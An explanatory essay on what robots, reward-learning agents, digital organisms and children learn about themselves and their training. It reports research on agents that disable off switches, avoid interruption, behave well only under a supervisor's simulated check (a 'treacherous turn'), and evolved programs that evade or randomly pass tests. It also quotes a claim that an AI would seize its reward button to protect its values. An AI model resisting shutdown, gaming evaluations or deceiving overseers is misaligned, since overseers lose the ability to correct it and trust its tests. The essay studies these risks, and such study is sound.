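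Later work removed some of this help. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that Hu and colleagues' method relies on clean outlines against a white background, and tests it on noisy and cluttered scenes, adding software to clean up the images and pick out the robot. *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning* (2023) also uses a single camera without depth measurements, but each picture still comes with the camera's settings and the robot's joint configuration.

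Chen and Tan used movement to find boundaries within the body. When one joint turns, everything beyond it moves and everything before it stays still. By moving the joints one at a time, their software learned which visible patches belonged to which rigid part. The same reasoning could separate the robot from the room, since a wall doesn't move with any joint, but Chen and Tan had already removed the room from the pictures.

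Movement sometimes wasn't enough for a robot to identify a part of its own body. One part of a simulated arm was a nearly uniform cylinder that looked almost the same turning as standing still. The software could barely tell from the pictures whether the part was moving, so a person had to describe it for a program that picked it out. This is a small, real example of the problem of the perfect simulation, in which two possibilities predict the same observations. Here the robot could have told them apart with another sensor.

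### A model that looks right and moves wrong

An agent may also be unable to tell how good its self-model is. Chen and Tan compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes. One had learned the axes from pictures, and the other from measured positions of the hand. The two produced pictures of almost equal quality, and which scored better depended on whether the background was white or black. But the model that learned its axes from pictures mispredicted the hand's position by an average of 34.2 millimetres, compared with 2.5 for the other.

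Both models predicted that the planned movements would bring the hand to within about 0.03 millimetres of its target. When the simulated arm carried them out, it missed by an average of 7.6 millimetres with the first model and 2.3 with the second. The robot wouldn't have discovered this difference while planning, because it has to compare its prediction with where its hand actually goes. In these experiments, the simulator or an outside camera supplied that measurement.

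On a real arm, the learned model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a standard engineering model that the researchers had calibrated. This suggests that a robot can learn things about its particular body that its designers' description leaves out. But the learned model was less accurate when the arm reached for targets without feedback. On the 12 targets that the arm could reach with both models, its median error was 6.0 millimetres, against 4.8 for the engineering model.

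### Feeling objects through the body

A model of the body can end up containing information about other things. In *Learning Awareness Models*, Amos, Dinh and colleagues (2018) simulated a hand with 13 motors and 132 sensor readings, including joint angles, forces and pressure, but no camera. In each episode, the hand grasped and released a box, a cylinder or an ellipsoid three times. A neural network learned to predict the hand's own readings up to 100 steps ahead. Its training data didn't include the object's shape.

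The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one to identify the shape from the first one's internal state. The second network could do this even when the hand was open and touching nothing. To predict how far the fingers will close next time, a network has to retain information about what stopped them last time. The researchers also recorded 1,140 trials over two days in which a real robotic hand grasped a foam wedge turned to different angles, and the network's internal state similarly contained information about the angle.

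Amos and colleagues use "awareness" to mean any information a predictive model contains about unobserved things. This is weaker than situational awareness, which an agent must be able to act on. But they also showed that a planner could use the model. When the goal was to increase pressure on the fingertips, the hand squeezed the object. Another solution it often found was to make a fist and press its fingertips into its own palm. When the goal was to make its future sensations as predictable as possible, the hand pulled away from the object.

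It is more plausible that the robot on the carpet could combine several warnings of a penalty into one hidden quantity because Amos and colleagues' network formed something similar for an object it never observed directly. But an object's shape affects dozens of sensors at every grasp, while a supervisor might affect a single reward once a day, so learning about the supervisor could take far more experience.

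The designers again set the division between body and world. Amos and colleagues treat the hand as a fixed platform whose sensors mark its boundary, so the network only has to predict the sensor readings, not decide which ones are its own. Because the network stores information about the hand and the object together, it would also be hard to identify one part of it as the self-model.

### Knowing where predictions fail

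An agent can learn about its abilities as well as its body. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a world model and a separate network, called a self-model, that tracked the world model's mistakes. The agent used the self-model to choose actions whose effects the world model would probably predict poorly, and so gathered the experience it most needed. It learned to predict the effects of its own movement, and began to pay attention to objects and gather them together. Its world model also helped it to detect and recognise objects.

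Such an agent knows something about itself that it couldn't get from any description of similar agents, because its errors depend on what it has learned so far. It doesn't need to know that it is a program, or that anyone wants it to improve. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot had a cruder version of this knowledge. It had no blueprint for checking the candidate models of its body, but the models tended to be less accurate where they disagreed more.

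*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* applies the method to a neural network, which changes its own structure and learns to predict how the changes affect its performance. Its predictions improve as it runs more experiments. This goes beyond what the robots learned because the network is learning about the system that does the learning, though someone still has to give it access to its own parts.

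### A self-model that nobody built in

All these agents had a self-model because their designers included one. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) looked for something similar in robots that had learned only a policy. A simulated four-legged robot cycled repeatedly through learning to walk, turn on the spot and hop, while others practised a single behaviour for just as long. The researchers grouped neurons that tended to be active together and checked which groups survived each change of task.

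In the robots whose tasks changed, the largest group of neurons, about 80 of the 150 in the network's first layer, was clearly more stable than the rest. Robots that only walked showed a much weaker pattern. When a robot learned a new behaviour, freezing the stable group did less harm than freezing an equally large group of other neurons, but damaging it did more. A six-legged robot and an arm showed the same stable pattern.

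Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group of neurons a minimal "self" because, they argue, the agent is the only thing common to every task. But the simulated physics also stayed the same in their experiment, so the neurons might represent how the ground pushes back as much as how the legs move. Researchers could separate the two by changing gravity and the body one at a time. The result still suggests that varied experience can produce reusable knowledge even when that isn't an explicit goal of training, which matters for a lifetime learner that has no world model. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues don't claim that the robot can reflect on itself or is conscious.

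### A shorter leg but no experimenter

None of these robots inferred that it was being trained, and most had no way to represent the idea. Chen and colleagues' network takes only a location and a set of joint angles as input. Their software could infer that a motor had stopped, but not that a researcher had unplugged it. The four-legged robot found that its leg was shorter but could not represent the possibility that someone had shortened it as a test.

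In an article from Columbia Engineering, Lipson describes self-modelling as "a primitive form of self-awareness" and the version in Chen and colleagues' study as "trivial compared to that of humans". The self-models in these experiments cover the robot's body and how to control it, and in Haber and colleagues' agent, a little of the agent's own abilities. They do not cover the training regime, and the robots had almost no information from which to learn about the experiment itself.

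## What agents without language learn about reward, interruption and testing

Agents that learn from reward are in closer contact with their training than the self-modelling robots were. Their developers reward, test and sometimes stop them. But these events can change an agent without giving it any information or any means of predicting the next such event.

A simple experiment can help distinguish an agent that uses information about its training from one that has only formed habits. Researchers freeze the agent's weights, so that it can no longer learn by updating them, and then change one feature of its training, such as which events bring reward or whether a supervisor steps in. If the agent can observe the change and adjusts to it, it was using information about that feature. If it behaves exactly as before, training may only have shaped its habits.

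This experiment cannot detect knowledge that the agent has no reason to act on. Researchers can look for such knowledge inside the network, as Amos and colleagues did when they read an object's shape from a simulated hand's internal state. But this method can also find information that the agent never uses. The best evidence comes from altering the internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

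### Reward as a change to the weights

In the simplest kind of policy-gradient learning, the training software changes the weights after each action by this rule:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action | state).

Here π(action | state) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The reward sets how far they move, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. The learning rate is a constant the developers choose.

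Suppose a household robot has a single weight, *w*, and drives across a pale carpet with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). At *w* = 0 the probability is 50%, and the gradient of its logarithm is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, a crossing that earns 1 point raises *w* to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. If the first crossing loses 4 points instead, *w* falls to −2 and the probability to 12%. The update uses the −4, but the policy never receives it as input. The robot now crosses less often but has no record of the penalty that caused the change.

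If the developers then froze *w* and began to give 100 points for every crossing, the robot would still cross 12% of the time. Practical methods are more elaborate and may, for instance, credit an action with rewards that arrive later. The reward still isn't an input to the policy unless the developers make it one.

### Why an agent might not want reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the tendencies that led the robot to notice the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it more inclined to press buttons, but nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that, so Turner expects it to go on caring about rubbish. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably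 prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, so an agent that finds a lazy way to clear the floor doesn't count.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot scores only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red things. Some learning methods have been proven to always find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which would soon destroy a real robot.

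In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods without a world model. He also allows that training on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward could be the only thing the tasks have in common. He accepts that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model what pressing it would do. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which the robot learns things, and a robot learning in a family home might find the button before it can model the effect of pressing it.

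The argument concerns what an agent wants and gives little reason to expect the agent to be ignorant of what the button does. Turner's robot understands that the button controls its own learning, which none of the self-modelling robots could represent. In a footnote, Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

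### Agents that predict reward

Many agents include a *critic*, a network that learns a value function. Developers often use the critic only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The policy, which chooses the actions, runs without it. The system as a whole then has information about reward that the policy may lack.

PlaNet, the planning system that Ngo and colleagues describe, uses its reward predictions whenever it acts, so altering its reward model while it was running would change its next plan. Dreamer, a later system of the same type, uses predicted rewards to train a policy on imagined sequences of events, and the finished policy acts without planning. The same alteration would not affect Dreamer's behaviour until its policy trained again.

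A planner like PlaNet falls outside Turner's restriction because it chooses actions by the reward it predicts. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from October 2024, reports that Gwern disagrees with Turner and considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. They disagree less about planners than about agents that have only a policy. But a planner acts on its own predictions, and if it has never seen anyone press the reward button, it has little basis for predicting what pressing it would do.

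### Agents that receive reward as an input

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an agent with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Its input at each step included its last action, the reward that followed and a flag showing whether the episode had ended. The agent kept its internal state across several episodes in the same randomly generated world, then started in a new world with a blank state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as learning at two speeds, with the weights changing slowly, once per set of episodes, and the internal state adapting within the set.

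One of the tasks resembled a row of slot machines, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying out. The agent had nothing to look at, so it could learn which machine was best only from its rewards. With five machines and 100 pulls, the trained agent won 78.7 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random choices and 78.3 for a method designed by statisticians for such problems. Its weights did not change while it played, so it must have used its rewards as evidence. In this sense it passes the frozen-weights test, which a plain policy-gradient agent fails.

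Duan and colleagues also put an agent in small mazes with a target at an unknown place. In the best of several training runs, which varied greatly, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. The agent had learned that the maze stays the same when an episode ends, which is a fact about its training regime. But it had trained on only two episodes per maze, and when the researchers let it continue for five, its routes became slightly longer again after the second. The two-episode limit in training may have caused this, but nothing suggests that the agent represented that limit.

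Reward can also give an agent clues about the experimenter's habits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised their experimenters. In one experiment, simulated agents had to learn during their lives which items were food and which were poison from the reward or punishment that followed eating. Some of the best networks ignored nearly everything they could see. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by predicting the opposite of its last reward. Shuffling the order solved the problem. These networks tracked a real feature of their training without needing any concept of an experimenter.

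Turner's restricted argument therefore covers only lifetime learners that have a policy and nothing else. An agent that takes in reward as part of its experience, or plans with a model that predicts reward, has to represent at least some of what brings reward. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would do so by design. These experiments don't show whether it would also want reward for its own sake.

### The robot that stays out of the rain

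Developers may also need to stop an agent while it is learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, going outside is worth only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its developers consider the outdoor job more important.

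Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as an action imposed on the robot, so that it looks as if the robot had decided to stop by itself. What the robot learns then depends on how it estimates the value of its actions. Q-learning and SARSA are two standard methods that keep such an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), for each action *a* in each state *s*. After an action earns reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

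Q-learning target = *r* + γ × (highest Q in *s′*)

SARSA target = *r* + γ × (Q of the action actually taken in *s′*).

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the robot reaches *s′* and an operator makes it stop, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action available there. SARSA uses the value of stopping, and so lowers the estimated value of the action that led to *s′*.

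Orseau and Armstrong use a small task to prove that this matters. In the task, γ is 0.5, and an agent can earn 0.9 and stay where it is, or earn 1 and move to a second place. It can earn 1 there too, but at least half the time an operator forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the best plan is to earn 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. Q-learning arrives at this estimate even if the operator keeps interrupting, so it keeps visiting the second place. With interruptions, that plan is worth less than 1.75, while staying put is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5), or 1.8. SARSA's estimates include the interruptions, so it learns to stay put.

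SARSA can therefore learn to avoid an operator without knowing that the operator exists. A slippery floor in the second location would lower its estimates in the same way. If the operator went home and the developers froze the estimates, the agent would still stay away from that location. An agent that knew the operator had been stopping it, and could see the operator leave, would go back at once.

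SARSA needs only a small change, so that when the operator forces an action, the method calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version and Q-learning both learn to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can always get from any state to any other and never stops trying every action. To keep trying them all, the agent must sometimes ignore the stop signal, especially early on, when it is least competent. Orseau and Armstrong also extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn any computable world without randomness, so greater intelligence alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

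Orseau and Armstrong also point out a case where this blindness would be unhelpful. If the operator shuts the robot down at two every morning, the robot should finish carrying its load and put it somewhere safe beforehand, which requires it to expect the interruption. They suggest this may need a completely different solution.

### What happens when someone overrules the agent

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) generalised the problem to any case in which the action taken differs from the one the policy chose, such as interruptions, safety limits, damaged motors and errors from compressing a network. They compared Q-learning with two forms of SARSA. "Empirical Sarsa" learns from the actions actually taken, while "Virtual Sarsa" learns from actions drawn from its policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair. They also tested *evolution strategies*,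 which try many slightly different policies and keep the changes that raise total reward.

In their main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10% of the time it gets the other. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In the real task, it earns 2 or 3. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

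| Method | Task chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
| An honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

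Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor and are penalised every time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor's later actions, so it avoids the real task, but it doesn't change its behaviour to pass the check. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well in the simulation and badly in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until supervision no longer constrains it. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best of the four despite their low scores, because developers can see from their failures that the scoring is flawed.

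The deceptive policy looks like evaluation awareness, but it consists of only three choices, and the agent always observes which state it is in. If the developers removed the supervisor and froze the policy, it would still complete the simulated task for 0 points when it could safely take 1. Like the robot that watches the hall light, it responds to a sign that usually accompanies supervision. If the simulation looked exactly like reality, the policy would have to act the same way in both, and the best policy would be to behave honestly.

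To predict whether an algorithm will respond to interruptions, developers have to look at exactly which actions it learns from. Earlier researchers had suggested that *on-policy* methods, which learn the value of the policy they are following, respond to interruptions, while *off-policy* methods such as Q-learning don't. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ends up behaving like Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt repeated the comparison in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can press a button that disables its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore interference with their actions, whether it comes from an operator or from the whisky, so they leave the off switch alone but drink the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disable the switch and avoid the whisky.

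This is a problem for any robot that must look after its body. Chen and colleagues' arm could identify a dead motor because its software compared each command with the movement that followed. The Q-learning agent learns only from the action that took place, so it discards this comparison. A robot that kept the comparison could detect damage, but it could also detect that someone had overruled it. Langlois and Everitt propose a partial solution in which developers treat drunkenness as an event in the world and interruptions as changes to the agent's actions. Q-learning would then avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone. But developers would have to know in advance which kind each event is, and a lifetime learner with a good self-model might notice both kinds.

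### Effects that no single learner looks for

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that rewarding an agent only for immediate results may not keep its behaviour simple if a second layer of training is added. The agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns it half a point more now but lowers its reward in the next round by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues expected each learner to defect because it counted only its present reward, and ordinary learners nearly always did.

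They then trained many learners side by side. At regular intervals, an outer program replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although their own learning rule still ignored the future. The outer program compared learners after earlier cooperation had raised their rewards, so it copied the weights of those that had cooperated.

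This happened even when the outer program made its selection after every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous round, so it tends to have a higher score at selection. They found the same effect in a version of Q-learning that ignored future rewards and had no outer program. This learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when the results were better. In 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

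Each policy in the population experiment contained one number and received no observations, so it could not represent its future self or the selection process. The outer program had still shaped the policies to serve a longer-term result. Researchers could test whether an agent with a larger network represents the delayed effect of its actions by showing it whether it will stay in the same game for the next round. An agent that represented this effect would cooperate only if it was going to stay.

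Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited another. This mostly worked, although learners in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Moving the learners did not work well in a simulated news service, where they predicted which articles people would click on. The researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations would change users' interests, and selection made those changes larger while also making the predictions accurate sooner.

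A company could create such an outer loop without meaning to if, every month, it copied the weights of its best-rated household robots into its worst-rated ones. A habit that took weeks to raise a robot's rating, such as putting things where the family would stop looking for them, could then spread through the fleet even if no robot planned more than a minute ahead.

### Organisms that stopped reproducing during the test

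Charles Ofria describes the clearest case of evolved behaviour under test in Lehman and colleagues' collection. He was studying how digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time, coped with harmful mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to prevent them from becoming faster during the study. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

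Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves, so the test recorded no improvement. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the tasks in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line while the organisms were running and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than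 its ancestors.

Only the first strategy depended on a difference between the test and ordinary life. A household robot could use the second. If it broke a rule at random on 1% of occasions, it would pass ten single inspections in a row about 90% of the time, without knowing what an inspection was. Developers who saw only the results might wrongly credit it with evaluation awareness.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. Ofria's account also describes repairs to a running system, with no controlled comparison. But his change to the inputs in effect tested the first strategy, and the result indicates that the organisms were responding to particular inputs. They didn't need to represent the deletion that followed, or to discover the danger during their own lives. The response had evolved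 through selection and was part of the program they inherited, so an organism could stop copying itself the first time it met the test inputs.

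## Whether children and animals know themselves before they understand others

Children and animals are the only capable lifetime learners that researchers can study. They inherit a good deal, as Ofria's organisms did, but they also learn from their own experience for years. If such a learner can know a lot about itself while understanding little about others, children should show signs of this as they grow up. They do show signs of knowing their bodies early, but other kinds of self-knowledge come later, and some seem to depend on other people.

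### Five kinds of self-knowledge

In 1988 the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge, each based on different information. He called each one a "self", although people rarely notice the divisions between them.

| Neisser's term | What a person knows | Nearest counterpart in a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological self | Where I am and what I am doing in my surroundings | Where its arm is and what its commands move |
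| Interpersonal self | That I am taking part in this exchange with someone | That a person is responding to it now |
| Extended self | What I have done before and expect to do again | Memories of the inspectors' earlier visits |
| Private self | That only I can feel this pain | That the people in the kitchen cannot see its plans |
| Conceptual self | What sort of person I am, in terms I learned from my society | That it is a robot that a company built for housework |

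Perceiving one's surroundings is enough for the ecological self. The conceptual self draws on a society's assumptions about people, so nobody could have it without some social knowledge. The private self also seems to require some understanding of other minds, because a child who notices that nobody shares her pain must have some idea that other people feel things. If Neisser is right, not all self-knowledge can come before social knowledge.

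He also held that the interpersonal self, like the ecological self, appears in earliest infancy. If so, infants start learning about their bodies and about people at the same time, and the question is how far each kind of knowledge develops without the other.

### Infants watching their own legs

Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, tested whether infants can pick out their own bodies by movement. They seated each infant in front of two television screens for four minutes. One showed the infant's legs live, and the other showed a recording of another infant's legs. All the infants wore yellow booties, and neither screen showed a face. An observer who didn't know which screen was which recorded where the infant looked.

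In one experiment, 20 five-month-old infants watched two screens, one showing their own legs live and the other showing another infant's legs. They spent 65% of their looking time on the other infant's legs. To prevent infants from comparing their legs with the screens, the researchers hid the legs of another 20 under a tray and a large bib. These infants spent 66% of the time on the other infant's legs. They could still have recognised their own clothes or the shape of their legs, so a third group of 20 saw their own legs on both screens, one live and one recorded a few minutes earlier. This group spent 69% of the time on the recording. Only the live picture moved in time with what the infants felt in their muscles and joints, so they probably told the two apart by matching the picture to the feeling.

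Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants recognize something as part of themselves when the movement they see perfectly matches the movement they feel, and as something else when the match is imperfect. A hanging mobile swings in its own rhythm when an infant kicks it, and a mother responds in her own way when the infant smiles, so neither matches the infant's movement perfectly. Watson had earlier proposed that infants form their first idea of a social being from such imperfectly matched responses. A robot can use much the same test of matching movement to find its own body.

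If he is right, knowing its own body helps a learner discover other agents. The kitchen robot could first learn what its commands control exactly, then look for things that respond to it less exactly. It might pick out its owner, who usually comes when it beeps, or a cat that runs away from its arm.

Bahrick and Watson also tested 29 three-month-olds. On average, the infants split their time almost equally between watching their own legs and watching another infant's, but only three were close to that average. Fourteen mostly watched their own legs and 12 mostly watched the other infant's. The researchers suggest that infants of this age are shifting from interest in themselves to interest in others, but they acknowledge that some infants may simply have preferred one side.

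The experiments show that some knowledge of the body comes early, but not that it comes before all social knowledge, because a five-month-old has already spent much of its life with people. Bahrick and Watson leave open whether the infants took the legs in the live video to be their own or only noticed that the video matched what they felt. The difference may not matter much for controlling a body, since an infant who knows which legs move when it kicks can already use that knowledge.

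Rochat and Striano similarly trace early self-knowledge to the infant's own actions and to the combined evidence of several senses, though they allow that exchanges with caretakers also play a role. They say unambiguous, explicit self-knowledge appears in the second year, and that many questions remain about what prepares infants to understand how others see them.

### A mark on the face

The usual test of explicit self-knowledge uses a mirror. An adult secretly puts a spot of colour on a child's face, and the child passes if they look in the mirror and touch the spot on their own face. According to the magazine Nautilus, developmental psychologists found that children begin to pass between 18 and 24 months of age.

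That age doesn't hold everywhere. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that hardly any of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years touched the mark. In rural parts of Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru, far fewer children aged three and four touched it than in the United States and Canada. It is implausible that most of these children had no concept of themselves. Some may have recognised their reflection and waited for an adult to tell them what to do about the mark.

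The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the test for animals. His 1977 review, *Self-Recognition in Primates*, describes how he left young wild-born chimpanzees alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but after two or three days they began using it to pick food from their teeth and groom places they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear with a red dye that they could neither feel nor smell. They touched the marks over 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before the test ignored the dye.

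Monkeys failed to recognize themselves in mirrors, including a macaque that had a mirror for more than 2,400 hours over five months. Yet monkeys can learn to use a mirror to find food, so they understand something about reflections. Gallup argues that they fail because they lack a sufficiently integrated concept of themselves.

Gallup and colleagues tested whether a self-concept depends on social contact by comparing wild-born chimpanzees with chimpanzees raised in isolation. Both groups spent nine days with a mirror. In the mark test that followed, the wild-born animals touched the marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones, which never used the mirror to examine themselves. This fits a theory Gallup takes from the sociologist Charles Cooley and the philosopher George Herbert Mead, that people become objects of their own attention by learning to see themselves as others see them.

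In another experiment, none of three isolated chimpanzees recognised itself. The researchers then housed two of them together for three months. Both showed early signs of self-recognition when tested again, while the one that stayed alone did not. This is weak evidence because there were only three animals. If two of them were going to improve anyway, there was a one-in-three chance that they would be the two housed together.

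Gallup himself offers other explanations. An isolated chimpanzee has never seen another chimpanzee, so it has no reason to find it odd that the one in the mirror acts only when it does. Isolation may also damage an animal's ability to learn, or make it too agitated in new situations to show what it knows. And before their capture, the wild-born animals had not only had company but also lived in a more varied environment than a laboratory cage.

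The scoring adds to the uncertainty. The early reports gave totals for whole groups, so readers can't tell how many times each animal touched its mark. When Calhoun and Thompson tested two chimpanzees in 1988, each touched its mark only twice in front of the mirror, though neither had touched it beforehand. Bard, Todd and colleagues add, in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, that researchers studying animals and those studying children developed their tests separately and have made different assumptions about what the tests measure.

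An animal can learn to recognise itself in the company of another species. Gallup notes that many chimpanzees that grow up in human homes recognise themselves in mirrors but avoid other chimpanzees. One of them, Vicki, learned to sort photographs of people and animals into two piles, and put her own picture with the people. She may have noticed how alike people and chimpanzees are, or she may have thought she was human, which would be the same kind of mistake a language model makes when it has read only about people and describes itself as one.

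### What did you think was in the box?

To test whether a child knows her own mind, which a mirror can't show, psychologists often use a familiar container with something unexpected inside. An adult shows a child a crayon box and asks what it contains. The child says crayons. The adult opens the box, shows her the birthday candles inside and closes it again. The adult then asks what an absent friend would think was in the box, and what the child herself thought was in it before it was opened.

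In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington found that children who misjudged another person's belief also tended to misreport their own earlier belief. Many three-year-olds say they had thought all along that the box contained candles, even though they gave a different answer a minute or two earlier.

A large analysis in 2001 by Henry Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference between children's answers about their own beliefs and about other people's. Sobel's *Growing out of your own mind* (2023) combined 91 papers and data sets, then separately examined the 37 in which the same child had answered both kinds of question. Younger children did better on their own past beliefs, and older ones did better on other people's. Sobel found the same reversal among 1,231 children aged three to five whom his laboratory had tested. Overall, 52% of them were right about themselves and 55% about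 the other person.

The difference was small, which may be why earlier researchers missed it. Sobel drew thousands of smaller samples from his data and found that a study with 30 children in each of two age groups would detect the reversal only about one time in ten. His laboratory always asked about the other person first, so some children might have changed their answer just because they were asked a second question. But children who answered the first question correctly changed their answer about as often as those who got it wrong, and other laboratories found the same pattern when they asked the questions in the opposite order.

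These questions may also be a poor measure of when children begin to understand belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that to pass such tests, a child must not only understand belief but also follow the story and hold back the true answer. In *False-belief understanding in infants*, Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) reviewed experiments that use infants' spontaneous behaviour to infer what they expect, and concluded that children can attribute false beliefs in their second year. Other researchers have had trouble replicating some of these experiments, and Sobel describes the issue as contentious.

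If the infant studies are right, children understand something about other people's beliefs around the age they begin to recognise themselves in a mirror. Explicit self-knowledge would then precede this understanding only briefly, if at all.

### Learning about belief late

Studies of deaf children help separate the effects of language from those of age. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many don't learn a full language until they meet other signers at school. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that about two-thirds of a group of deaf children aged 8 to 13 failed a false-belief test that most hearing children pass by five. Later studies found that deaf children who sign with deaf parents from birth pass at about the usual age, so the delay comes from missing language and conversation, not from deafness itself.

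Nicaraguan Sign Language provides a more extreme case. Deaf pupils created it after schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and its first users grew up with few signs for thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested some of them as adults and reported in 2009 that they did worse on a task requiring little language than younger signers who had learned a richer form of the language. Two years after the first test, some of the older signers had learned more signs for mental states and did better.

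Decades of living among people had not given these adults a full grasp of false belief. Yet they must have known a great deal about their bodies, their abilities and what other people wanted from them. This is some of the best evidence that an intelligent learner can know itself well in practical ways and still struggle to reason about mistaken beliefs. However, the groups were small, and a person can fail a test about a picture story but still notice when a friend is mistaken in daily life.

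Children who can hear also benefit from social experience. Those with several older siblings tend to understand false belief earlier than those with no siblings, and researchers can speed up a child's progress by repeatedly showing her that her predictions about what others will say are wrong.

### Direct access or a shared theory

Most adults feel that they know their own beliefs directly and have to work out everyone else's. On the *direct-access* account, this feeling is broadly correct, because a person has some inner means of detecting her own beliefs and wishes. She may understand other people by imagining herself in their place. On the *shared-theory* account, a child gradually develops one theory of how minds work and applies it to everybody, including herself.

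Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, argues that children use the same theory to understand their own minds and other people's. Three-year-olds make the same mistakes about their own recent thoughts as about other people's, and she argues that they shouldn't if they could look up their own beliefs. Their self-knowledge improves at about four, when they start to think of beliefs as representations that can be wrong. She suggests that adults feel they know their own minds directly because they are like experts who see an answer at once and don't notice the inference behind it.

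The philosopher Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compares four accounts:

- People have separate mechanisms for reading their own minds and other people's.
- They have one mechanism, which gets information about their own minds in a special way.
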